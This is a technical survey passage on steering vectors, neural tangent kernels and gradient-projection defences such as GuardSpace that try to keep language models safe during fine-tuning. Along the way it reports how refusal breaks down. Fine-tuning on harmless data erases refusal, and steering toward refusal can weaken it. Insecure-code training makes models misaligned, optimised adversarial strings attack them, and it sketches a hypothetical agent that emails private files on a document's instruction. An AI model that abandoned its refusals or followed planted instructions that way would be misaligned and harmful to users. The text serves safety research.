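Tan and colleagues built steering vectors for 40 datasets covering personality traits, sycophancy, truthfulness and risky attitudes in AI systems, and tested them on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Earlier work had mostly reported average effects, but Tan and colleagues calculated the slope separately for each input and found a wide spread within every dataset, including negative values. On several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs.

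These were ordinary test questions from the same source as the training questions, so they were not rare inputs in any sense.

The format of the question explains some of the spread. On some datasets, a vector could work much better when the desired answer was labelled B than when it was labelled A, and on others the reverse was true. Whether the desired answer was Yes or No had similar effects. These effects persisted even though Tan and colleagues had randomised the labels when they built the vectors. On many datasets, the labels didn't explain most of the variation.

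They also tested distribution shift by adding prompt instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually still worked, although less well on average. The vectors transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This is a drawback for safety, because a developer usually steers a model to get behaviour it would not otherwise show.

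### What predicts a reliable vector

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Joschka Braun, looks for the cause in the training activations. Braun built vectors for 36 of these datasets on Llama 2-7B-Chat and found two good predictors of reliability. Vectors were more reliable and reversed fewer inputs when the difference for each training pair pointed more closely in the same direction as the average difference, and when the activations with and without the behaviour overlapped less along the steering direction.

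To see why agreement matters, suppose that half of the training differences are (1, 3) and the other half are (1, −3). Their average is (1, 0), which keeps the small component they share but loses the larger one entirely. Each difference has a cosine similarity of only 0.32 with the average and is more than three times as long. A separate vector for each half of the data would work far better.

Braun also made vectors from seven styles of training prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Changing the prompts therefore doesn't seem to prevent these failures. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to approximate many behaviours.

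The same predictors hold up on newer models. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

signal-to-noise ratio = ‖v‖² / (variance with the behaviour + variance without it)

Each variance is summed over all coordinates of the activation. The correlation between this ratio and steerability was 0.76 overall and 0.74 when Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for the dataset or the layer. They note that this is only a correlation, so raising the ratio might not make a vector work better.

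They also ran an experiment on artificial data that complicates Braun's conclusion. They generated activations in which the behaviour was a single direction, mixed with other features that acted as noise. The average difference recovered the true direction better when the signal-to-noise ratio was higher, with a rank correlation of 0.91. So a vector with poor agreement and poor separation could be unreliable because the behaviour has no single direction, or because the training pairs were too noisy to reveal one. Larger training sets would help only in the second case.

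### Detecting a behaviour and causing it

Separation measures how well a direction detects a behaviour, but a direction that detects well can still steer poorly. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression gave the best detectors of deception and high-stakes situations, while the plain difference of averages steered better. For sycophancy it was the other way round. The best layer for steering could also come well before the best layer for detection.

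*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which directions in the outputs of attention heads detect a concept well but suppress it when added. Subtracting them promotes the concept. The effect was reliable and appeared in several combinations of model and concept. It may occur because some heads respond to a concept by counteracting it, so their output would correlate with the concept while suppressing it.

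*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) separates concepts into three cases by how a layer represents them. If the layer doesn't represent the concept yet, no steering method can work there. If the concept already lines up with the directions the model's output layer reads, a difference of averages works. Linearity fails only in the third case, where the layer represents the concept nonlinearly, so a difference of averages fails but a nonlinear method might succeed.

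Linear reasoning can also explain weak steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tests the first-order rule that a direction's effect depends only on how far it pushes along the difference of averages. The study compared 14 directions, from a probe's direction to the difference of averages, and allowed each the same amount of side effects. The rule needed one steering measurement per case, and its predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 to 1.00 in all six combinations of concept and model. The probe's direction steered weakly because its cosine similarity with the difference of averages was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed it to be pushed only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as the difference of averages, which was too little to compensate.

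For sentiment, the rule underestimated the effects of some directions on two of the models. These effects were up to 1.51 times that of the difference of averages, where the rule predicted 1.19. A correlation over 14 directions also does not show which individual inputs moved the wrong way.

### When steering towards refusal weakens it

Sometimes even the average effect is the opposite of what was intended. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) built vectors meant to make models refuse harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B refused 78% of the requests without steering, but only 36% to 44% with the vector added, depending on the layer. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell from 62% to between 24% and 52%.

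Their correction uses the second derivatives of a loss, the negative log-probability of a word that signals the desired behaviour (such as the "I" of "I can't help with that"). They estimate the loss's Hessian with respect to the steering vector, averaged over 12 prompts, and subtract the vector's components along the 15 directions in which the loss curves most strongly.

The subtraction removes only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, yet Qwen then refused 88% to 98% of requests and Llama 74% to 76%. The corrected vector beat the original vector with its sign reversed by 23 to 38 percentage points in the four cases tested. It also did better than the original vector in all 25 comparisons of longer generated text, which covered sentiment and sycophancy as well as refusal. Each comparison used 50 completions, so small differences would mean little, but the gains on refusal are large.

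This Hessian has two parts. One comes from the curvature of the network's later layers. The other comes from converting logits into a log-probability, and would exist even if every logit changed in exact proportion to the push. Azizi and colleagues report that the second part typically dominates, so the directions they remove are mostly ones along which a small push changes the logits a great deal. Removing them clearly helps, but this doesn't prove that the network's curvature caused the original failure, which may have had more to do with a badly chosen direction.

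Their figures for individual inputs are also hard to interpret. When they steered with only the high-curvature part of each vector, models favoured the wrong word on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the model, task and layer. Random directions gave rates of 60% to 86% in most cases, so a high rate alone doesn't show that a direction is harmful.

These problems also occur with steering methods other than contrastive vectors and in larger models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three such methods on up to 36 models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many of the models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

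### How far the effect stays proportional

The second assumption concerns the size of the push. With s, c and t as the first, second and third derivatives of the model's loss along the steering direction, measured at α = 0 on one input,

change in loss = sα + ½cα² + ⅙tα³ + higher terms

The LessWrong post *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive* counts a push as safe while the second and third terms, taken at their absolute values, add up to no more than a fraction τ of the first. Dividing by α turns this condition into

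½|c|α + ⅙|t|α² ≤ τ|s|

The left side grows with α, so the safe radius is the value at which the two sides are equal. Solving the quadratic equation gives

safe radius = (−3|c| + √(9c² + 24τ|s||t|)) / (2|t|)

If t is zero, the radius is simply 2τ|s|/|c|.

For example, let s = 2, c = 4, t = 18 and τ = ½. The square root is √(144 + 432) = 24, so the radius is (−12 + 24)/36, or one third. At that strength the linear term is 0.67, and the quadratic and cubic terms are 0.22 and 0.11, which add up to half of it. If the tolerance τ is one tenth instead, the radius is about 0.09.

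At full strength, α = 1, the linear prediction is 2. The true change depends on the signs of the other terms:

| Second derivative | Third derivative | Linear prediction at α = 1 | Actual change at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 2 | 7 |
| −4 | −18 | 2 | −3 |
| 4 | −12 | 2 | 2 |

The table assumes that all higher derivatives are zero. In the second row, a weak push has the expected effect and a full-strength push reverses it, so an input can move the wrong way even though the direction is right for it. A slope fitted over strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, like the one Tan and colleagues used, can't distinguish this from an input on which the direction is wrong at every strength, but a slope measured at a very small α can. In the third row, the corrections cancel and the linear prediction is exact, although the radius is only 0.37. The formula gives a conservative radius because it ignores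 the signs of the corrections.

The radius does not account for the higher-order terms. Like the reliability score for attribution patching, it uses only derivatives at the starting point, so it will miss a sharp bend further along the steering direction.

The post tested the formula on eight models from four families, the largest with 3 billion parameters, using 120 inputs per model and seven ways of finding directions. For each input it compared the predicted radius with the largest push at which the measured effect still passed a linearity test. Where both could be measured, the correlation was between 0.49 and 0.80, depending on the model, so the formula is a useful but rough guide.

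Across 43 combinations of model, layer and method, a median of 92% of inputs failed the linearity test at α = 1, with a range of 52% to 100%. A wider summary of all eight models gave a median of 89% and a minimum of 39%. These models are small, and larger ones may well behave differently, since the perturbations that Nettasinghe and Joseph followed through GPT-2 became more linear as the model grew. But in the models tested, adding a steering vector of the usual size took most ordinary inputs outside the linear range.

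### Steering outside the linear range

A steering vector can still change behaviour as intended at strengths where its effect is no longer linear. If half strength raises a score by 2 and full strength raises it by 2.2, the effect is far from proportional but still in the right direction. Proportionality matters when someone uses the effect at low strength to predict the effect at high strength, or claims that a direction means the same thing at every strength. To control behaviour, a developer mainly needs the effect to have the right sign on each input, be large enough and leave the text coherent.

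In one of the post's tests, staying within the safe radius gave worse results. The test used an unlearning benchmark, where the aim is to make a model forget dangerous knowledge while keeping its other abilities above a set minimum. The standard method pushes along ten "forget" directions with a large fixed strength, between 3 and 54 times the safe radius depending on the tolerance, and it succeeds. At every tolerance tried, limiting the push to the radius removed less of the dangerous knowledge and took the model's other abilities below the minimum.

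Even larger fixed pushes, at 25 to 430 times the radius, also did too much damage. The workable strength was somewhere in between and could only be found by trial and error. This makes some sense, because the model has to lose the knowledge altogether, and a small, proportional change in its behaviour would not do that.

The radius did better in a second test, which pushed a chat model towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. A language model judge rated the push based on the radius above the strongest fixed push, for both effect and coherence, on 37 of 45 prompts. A smaller judge did so on only 21, and the steered model, judging itself, on 29. Using the strongest fixed push as the comparison also favoured the radius somewhat, because very strong pushes are known to degrade text.

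The 92% figure is the share of inputs on which a linear explanation of the effect stops being valid, not the share on which steering fails. Steering did fail in practice on the reversed inputs of Tan and colleagues, which were also common, and an average effect can hide both problems.

### Adapting the strength to the input

One remedy keeps the direction and lets the strength vary. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, replace the fixed α with a number computed from the activation:

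new activation = a + (u·a + b)·v

Here v is the usual steering direction, scaled to length 1. Training chooses the vector u and the constant b at each layer from as few as ten example prompts with completions. Hsu and colleagues let the steering strength differ from one word to the next, and even change sign, but the new activation is still a linear function of the old one plus a constant.

They tested four models with up to 70 billion parameters on 11 tasks, with 50 test prompts for each. These are some of the average accuracies:

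| Task | Fixed strength | Strength computed from the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding repetition | 58.5% | 93.8% |
| Step-by-step arithmetic problems | 42.0% | 76.0% |
| Translation into Chinese or French | 43.3% | 65.0% |
| Positive sentiment | 86.0% | 87.5% |
| Refusing unsafe requests | 95.0% | 94.5% |
| Elaborate vocabulary | 81.8% | 77.0% |

Fixed steering worked about as well as the new method for sentiment and refusal, and better for vocabulary. The new method's large gains came on tasks where a response needs different amounts of steering at different points. Some of the improvement may instead come from setting a separate strength for each layer, since the fixed baseline used one strength for all layers. Another adaptive method, which did not set a separate strength for each layer, did no better than fixed steering on average.

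A control experiment raises doubts about how much the direction matters. On Qwen2.5-7B, a random direction with computed strengths reached 72.4%, compared with 65.1% for a proper steering direction with a fixed strength. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, however, the proper direction scored higher, 74.4% to 65.6%. When the strength can vary, successful steering is weak evidence that the direction represents the concept.

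*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (Becker, Chu and Lao, 2026) reports the share of prompts that moved in the intended direction, which is closer to what a developer needs to know. For each prompt, the method uses the similarity between the steering vector and a vector for the prompt's concept to choose a range of plausible strengths, then tries several and measures the effect of each. Just over 77% of prompts moved as intended. On one dataset the share was 72.6%, compared with 42% for a fixed vector.

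That is an improvement, but steering still failed on nearly a quarter of prompts. Trying several strengths also takes extra computation and requires a score to show which strength worked. Such a score is available for multiple-choice questions but usually not for open-ended conversations.

### Adapting the direction to the input

Changing the strength can't help much if different inputs need different directions. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separately sorts the activations with and without the desired behaviour into a few clusters, then pairs clusters from the two groups so that the differences between them point in similar directions. Each pair provides one steering direction, and for each new input the method uses the direction that best fits the input's activation. This is the natural fix for the earlier example, where half of the differences were (1, 3) and half were (1, −3).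 On a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, the method improved a combined score for truthful and informative answers by an average of 9.9% over the best single-direction method.

Other methods move activations along curved paths. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) maps activations into a space of polynomial features, moves them in a straight line there and maps the result back, which produces a curved path through the original space. In tests on artificial data, its advantage over linear steering grew as the data became more curved. It also beat linear steering on two small language models. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to move each activation along its own path in several steps. On AxBench, a benchmark where prompting the model often beats steering, it was the first learned method to beat prompting consistently,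 even for concepts it had not seen in training. The paths it learned were curved and differed from one token to another, which is some evidence that adding a single fixed vector oversimplifies the change needed.

However, the main results for all three methods are averages. A higher average could come from steering shifting behaviour the wrong way on fewer inputs or from larger effects on inputs where it already shifted behaviour the right way, and only the first would make steering more dependable.

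Adaptive methods can also fail on rare inputs, because the rule that chooses the steering direction or strength must extrapolate to prompts unlike those in its training data. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) points out that an unusual prompt can align with the undesired direction by chance and so be steered more strongly than the data justify. Its method weakens the steering or turns it off when the training pairs provide little support near the prompt's activation. This limits the harm that steering can do on unfamiliar prompts. But if a developer relies on steering to make a model refuse dangerous requests, an unusual dangerous request may reach the model with that safeguard turned off.

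## Neural tangent kernels: predicting the outcome of fine-tuning

Developers change a model's behaviour more often by fine-tuning, or training it further on a smaller set of examples, than by steering its activations while it runs. Fine-tuning can also change the model's behaviour on inputs that look unrelated to those examples, and developers can't test every possible input afterwards. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) gives a first-order forecast of the effect on any input before the training run.

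### The linearised network

Let θ₀ be the weights before fine-tuning and θ the weights after it. The linearised network replaces the true output f(x; θ) with

f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

where ∇f(x; θ₀) is the gradient of the output on input x with respect to the weights. This approximation is linear in the weights but not in x, because the gradient can depend on x in complicated ways.

Suppose the developer takes one step of gradient descent on a training example x′. The step changes the weights by −ηc·∇f(x′; θ₀), where η is the learning rate and c is the rate at which the loss grows with the output on x′. Substituting this into the linearised network gives

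change in output on x ≈ −ηc·K(x, x′), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀)

K is the neural tangent kernel. If K(x, x′) is positive, training that raises the output on x′ also raises the output on x. If K(x, x′) is zero, training on x′ does not change the output on x. For example, if K(x′, x′) is 6 and K(x, x′) is 3, training that raises the output on x′ by 2 raises the output on x by 1.

For many training examples and a squared-error loss, the fully trained linearised network has the output

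f(x; θ₀) + K(x, X)·K(X, X)⁻¹·(Y − f(X; θ₀))

where X stands for all the training inputs and Y for their targets. If the real network behaved like its linearisation, a developer could calculate the result of fine-tuning without doing any. Influence functions also multiply gradients together, but they look back at what a training example contributed.

### Why very wide networks follow the kernel

The formula is accurate only if the gradients, and therefore the kernel, stay nearly constant during training, as they do in a very wide network. Suppose a layer has m neurons and the network divides each neuron's contribution by √m, so that the gradient for each weight is about 1/√m. Moving m weights by about 1/√m each can then change the output by about 1, because m × 1/√m × 1/√m = 1. The quadratic term also has m contributions, but each is only about 1/√m × (1/√m)², so their sum is about 1/√m. With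 10,000 neurons, the quadratic term is about 1% of the linear term.

Jacot and colleagues proved in 2018 that the kernel stays constant during training as the network's width goes to infinity. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026) lists the conditions: random starting weights, a particular scaling of the network and an infinitesimal learning rate. Fine-tuning starts from pre-trained weights and takes steps of finite size, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. The same paper measured the kernel of a model that handles images and text and found that it nearly tripled in a single step.

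### Behaviour that needs two conditions

Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, that both start at zero. Its output is u on one common kind of input, v on another, and uv on a rare input that combines the two. For example, u could be how readily an AI agent follows instructions it finds in documents, v how readily it sends emails without asking, and uv how readily it emails private files to a stranger when a document tells it to.

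The gradient of uv is (v, u), which is (0, 0) at the start. The kernel between the rare input and every other input is therefore zero, and the linear model predicts no change in the output on the rare input, however the weights change. If training on the common inputs brings each weight to 0.5, that output is actually 0.25. The forecast can also fail when the weights start near zero. If both start at 0.01 and reach 0.5, the linear model predicts an output of about 0.01, which is 25 times too small.

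The forecast would be just as wrong on a common input, but ordinary testing would soon reveal the error. The linear model can handle two conditions if the original network already has a feature that detects them together. Training then only has to change the one weight attached to that feature, and the gradient for that weight isn't zero. The forecast fails when training has to build the combination by changing two weights. Training probably has to do this more often for rare combinations, because pre-training will have taught the network many of the common ones.

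In *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026) prove a more general result about facts. Let g(p) be the gradient of a model's score for a claim p. Suppose every small update that raises the score for p must lower the score for "not p" by the same amount. Then g(not p) = −g(p). They also show that any consistent rule for getting the gradient of "p and q" from g(p) and g(q) must be bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each gradient separately, like a product. Reversing the signs of both gradients therefore leaves the result unchanged.

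But "p and p" means the same as p, and "not p and not p" means the same as "not p". The rule would therefore require g(p) to equal −g(p), which is possible only if the gradient is zero. So first-order updates can't guarantee that a model that learns two facts also learns their conjunction, although a particular update or higher-order effects may still make it do so.

Chang and colleagues found that Qwen3 and Olmo3 models don't meet even the condition for negation. Consistency requires the gradients for a fact and its negation to have a cosine similarity of −1, but the measured similarity was about 0.85. A typical small update that makes a model more confident of a fact will therefore also raise its score for the negation. The linear approximation is useful here because it predicts this side effect, which a developer might not expect.

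### How linear fine-tuning is in practice

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) ran the first broad test on language models in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small model that fills in missing words, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. On 12 of the tasks, the kernel alone reached at least 90% of the accuracy of real fine-tuning. On eight of those 12, fine-tuning also counted as nearly linear.

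The standard for "nearly linear" was lenient. The linearised network had to achieve at least half of the improvement that real fine-tuning did, and the kernel had to change by less than a set amount. Malladi and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand. These are some of the accuracies with 64 examples per class:

| Task | Real fine-tuning | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
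| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

Malladi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning is nearly linear when the prompt turns the task into one the pre-trained model can almost do already, because its weights then need only a small adjustment. For film reviews, the model can fill in "great" or "terrible". For question types, the prompt was just a colon, which gave the model little information about the task. If this explanation is right, linear forecasts are least reliable when fine-tuning teaches a model new behaviour, which safety researchers would most want to forecast.

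More recent measurements cover larger models. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) reports average first-order errors between 0.0007 and 0.018 for four language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, with the smallest errors in the two largest. *Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (2025) measured the error in six models when fine-tuning moved the weights by only 0.05% to 0.25%. Low average errors on simple tasks are good evidence that the approximation works on typical inputs, but not that it works on rare ones.

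### Keeping fine-tuning close to linear

A developer can also try to make fine-tuning more linear by adding a penalty of (λ/2)·‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, which discourages the weights from moving far. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, prove bounds on what this achieves after training for a time t:

distance moved by the weights ≤ 2AR·(1 − e^(−λt))/λ

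gap between the real and linearised outputs ≤ 2A²R·(4BR/λ + 1)·(t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ)

Here A is the fastest rate at which the outputs can change with the weights, B is the fastest rate at which the gradients can change, and R is the size of the model's errors before fine-tuning.

The weights can't move further than 2AR/λ, however long training lasts. But the bound on the gap between the real and linearised networks keeps growing with t, and even an extremely strong penalty doesn't bring that bound to zero. This is because the proof applies the penalty only to the real network, so a strong penalty holds the real weights in place while the linearised network continues to learn.

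The proof assumes squared loss, gradient descent in very small steps, and limits on A and B within some region around the original weights. It measures the gap only on the training inputs, so it guarantees nothing about other inputs, rare or common.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues tested the penalty on RoBERTa-base with LoRA, a method that trains small matrices added to the model's weights. They used the more common cross-entropy loss and AdamW optimiser, which the proof doesn't cover. On film reviews, the results were:

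| Penalty λ | Distance moved | Gap from linearised outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

A weak penalty kept the weights much closer to their original values but made the gap larger. The strongest penalty reduced the gap by 39% and lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. On a second task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, a penalty of 10 cut the gap from 1.47 to 1.12 with almost no loss of accuracy. The penalty can therefore reduce the gap, but only if it is fairly strong. The gap combines the errors on all inputs into one number, so we can't tell from it whether a few inputs account for most of the error.

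### Attention and feature learning

Language models rely heavily on attention, and Miñoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026), in *Influence Malleability in Linearized Attention*, found that attention can keep a network from approaching its kernel limit. Their "linearised attention" is linear in a different sense from the linearised network. It replaces the exponential in the softmax with a straight line, which leaves the product XXᵀX, where X is a table of all the training inputs. They passed the result to a two-layer network, trained it on images, and measured how far its predictions were from those of the infinitely wide kernel:

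| Dataset and network | Distance at width 16 | Distance at width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, no attention | 45.1 | 39.2 |
| Handwritten digits, attention | 10.3 | 43.4 |
| Small photographs, no attention | 246.2 | 56.9 |
| Small photographs, attention | 3.7 | 12.6 |

Without attention, the network approached its kernel limit as it grew wider, as the theory predicts, but with attention it moved away from the limit. On photographs, though, the network with attention was still closer to its limit than the network without it at both widths.

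Miñoza and colleagues estimate that the attention network would need about 10¹⁸ neurons to follow the kernel on handwritten digits. They derive this figure from an upper bound on the error, so that many neurons would be enough, but fewer might also work. Their attention step has no trained weights and no softmax, which makes it very different from the attention in a language model.

A linearised network can only reweight the features it started with, but a network whose kernel changes during training can learn new ones. In the uv example, the gradient on the rare input changes from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) during training. Its kernel value with each common input rises from 0 to 0.5, which can't be predicted from the kernel measured before training. Further training on either common input now affects the rare input too.

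Better theories of feature learning may not solve the problem of rare inputs. Simon and colleagues write that current work on theory is mostly about accurate average-case predictions and coarse aggregate statistics.

### Forecasts of safety behaviour

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares linearised and real fine-tuning input by input on safety behaviour, so the claim that kernel forecasts miss rare dangerous behaviour is an inference from cases like the uv example. In the closest work, Chang and colleagues checked that the first-order approximation is useful for small updates to language models, but they studied facts rather than safety behaviour.

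Some evidence suggests that safety can change nonlinearly during fine-tuning. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary instructions and tracked how far its weights moved in a "danger direction", the direction in which training on harmful examples moves them. While the weights moved from 0 to 6.0 in this direction, a safety score for the model's answers fell only from about 5 to 4. The weights then moved more slowly, but the score dropped below 1. Extrapolating linearly from the first phase would have greatly underestimated the loss of safety.

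This is not a direct test of the linearised network, because the weights also moved in other directions. The score also rates whole answers, which can switch suddenly from refusal to compliance as the logits change steadily. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) suggests that curvature may be another cause, by bending fine-tuning towards weights that matter for safety.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models trained on insecure code for 40 steps gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. At step 8, they had already learned the coding task but were still aligned. The uv example would produce a similar delay, because the product of two small weights stays tiny until both have grown. But a linearised network also learns some things faster than others, so the delay alone isn't evidence against linearity.

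First-order methods have also had some success at predicting unexpected harm. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) scored training examples by how similar their gradients were to those of harmful answers. This score is essentially a compressed version of the kernel, computed on only the last four blocks of the model. In models that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, it separated the insecure examples from similar secure ones with an AUROC of 0.604 for a Qwen model and 0.865 for a Mistral model. The gradients came from models that were already misaligned, so the result explains the harm after the fact.

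In a second experiment, which was closer to a forecast, Reddy and colleagues used a model with 0.6 billion parameters to score 939,343 examples from Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, and removed the 20% whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers. They then trained other models on the rest and attacked them by adding an optimised string of tokens to harmful requests. For Qwen 3 1.7B, the attack succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 47.7% after training on all the data and 47.3% when a language model had chosen which examples to remove.

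Such strings almost never appear in ordinary text, so a first-order score based on ordinary unsafe answers also helped on very rare inputs. This is evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis. But the filter only has to rank training examples well enough to lower the average success rate, which is much easier than predicting the model's output on a particular rare input.

### Chaining small linearisations

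A single linearisation can fail because fine-tuning is one large step. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, instead linearise each training step separately and add up the results:

f(x; θ_T) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Σ ∇f(x; θ_{t−1})·(θ_t − θ_{t−1})

The sum runs over all T training steps. Because the method recomputes the gradient before every step, it can follow features as they develop. If u and v rise together from 0 to 0.5 in equal steps, uv rises from 0 to 0.25. The method's estimate of this increase is 0 with one step, 0.125 with two, 0.225 with ten and 0.2475 with a hundred.

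Jeffares and colleagues tested this telescoping approximation on a small network that learned to tell handwritten 3s from 5s. Its average error was orders of magnitude lower than that of a single linearisation, and was negligible when the learning rate was small. The Adam optimiser makes larger updates, so the approximation needs a lower learning rate to be as accurate.

The method requires the gradient on every training and test example at every step, which probably takes too much compute for very large models. It also needs the full training run, and by the end of that run a developer can test the fine-tuned model on the input directly. Telescoping is therefore more useful for explaining a failure than for forecasting one. Each step has its own kernel, so the sum shows which training examples changed the output, and when.

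A second-order forecast adds the quadratic term from the Taylor expansion. For uv, this gives exactly 0.25 in a single step, but the developer still has to know where training will move the weights.

Jeffares and colleagues also provide some of the only evidence on how tangent kernels behave on unusual inputs. They trained networks on tables of data, including one about houses, and tested them on sets with a growing share of inputs far from the average. As that share grew, the networks' performance fell faster than that of gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. The networks' largest kernel values also grew, which means a training step could change the output on an unusual input far more than on any training example.

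A developer could look for large kernel values to find inputs on which fine-tuning might have unexpectedly strong effects. This check would miss the rare input in the uv example, because its kernel values are zero before training.

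## Protecting safety behaviour during fine-tuning with first-order constraints

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model stop refusing harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training until it complied with none of the harmful requests in a benchmark. After they fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a popular dataset, it complied with 85.7% of the harmful requests.

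It is hard to predict how much fine-tuning on harmless data will lower a model's refusal rate. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on up to five kinds of harmless data, and refusal rates fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Training on maths problems lowered them by at most 5.6 percentage points. Training on code lowered the rate by 0.3 points in one model and by 64.5 points, from 78.1% to 13.6%, in another.

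A common defence is to find the directions in weight space that safety depends on and keep every update at right angles to them. This is first-order because it assumes that a straight line in any of the remaining directions stays safe however far the weights move along it.

### Removing the part of an update that affects safety

Let the columns of a matrix U be the protected directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. If g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, the developer trains with

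g − U·(Uᵀg)

Uᵀg gives the gradient's component along each protected direction, and the subtraction removes those components. If safety depends on only a few directions out of billions, this should leave nearly all directions free for learning the new task.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes two methods that apply the constraint at different times. SafeLoRA projects the update once, after training, while AsFT constrains the update at each training step. Another method, SafeGrad, removes the part of the task gradient that conflicts with a safety gradient. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the idea in reverse, to protect general abilities during safety training.

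GuardSpace, a method from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, works with activations. Let the columns of X be the activations that enter one layer while the model reads a set of harmful prompts, and let W be the layer's weights. GuardSpace finds the directions in which X has no component at all, called its null space, and builds a matrix P that projects onto them. It then restricts the update to the form BAP, where A and B are small trainable matrices. Since PX = 0,

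(W + BAP)·X = W·X

The layer's output on those prompts stays the same however large A and B become. If this holds in every trained layer, the whole network processes the prompts as it did before fine-tuning. The guarantee doesn't depend on small steps, so curvature can't break it on the prompts it covers. But it covers only the text of the prompts, not the reply, so strictly it protects only the first token of a refusal. With hundreds of prompts, few directions are likely to be exactly empty, so in practice the guarantee is probably approximate.

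Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on school maths problems, with some harmful examples mixed in, and measured how often it gave unsafe answers to new harmful prompts. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 2.4%.

| Harmful examples in the data | Ordinary LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 56.0% | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 60.0% | 20.8% | 2.4% |

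GuardSpace outperformed AsFT only when the data contained harmful examples. The projection provided most of the protection. Without it, the rate at 10% harmful data was 52.0%. GuardSpace also chooses starting values for A and B that matter little for safety, but dropping this step only raised the rate to 5.2%. Attacks on the protected model rarely succeeded at any point in eight passes through the training data, while more than 20% succeeded on an unprotected model after six or seven passes.

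This protection can fail on harmful prompts unlike those in the sample. Suppose that activations have three coordinates and that the harmful prompts in the sample give (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). P then keeps only the third coordinate. If fine-tuning adds half of that coordinate to the layer's output, the output stays the same for the sampled prompts but shifts by 1 for an unusual harmful prompt with the activation (1, 0, 2). In the experiments, the model gave unsafe answers 24.8% of the time when the sample had 120 prompts, and 4% to 6% of the time when it had more than 220. These rates are averages, so a few rare unprotected prompts would barely change them.

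### How curvature can bend the path

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that all such defences offer false reassurance, because curvature bends fine-tuning towards the directions that safety depends on. They measure safety loss by how far the model's answers to safety prompts move from the original model's. For a small weight change d, this loss is about ½dᵀFd, where F is the Fisher information matrix. F acts as a Hessian here, measuring how sharply safety loss curves in each direction. There is no first-order term because they assume the original model's safety behaviour is optimal.

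Their argument needs three conditions:

1. Safety is sensitive to only a few directions. F has a curvature of at least λ along each of these and almost none along the rest.
2. The first fine-tuning gradient, g, has almost no component along the sensitive directions.
3. As the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions. In symbols, the vector F^½·P·H·g has a length of at least γ, where H is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss and P now projects onto the sensitive directions. The factor F^½ multiplies each direction by the square root of its safety curvature.

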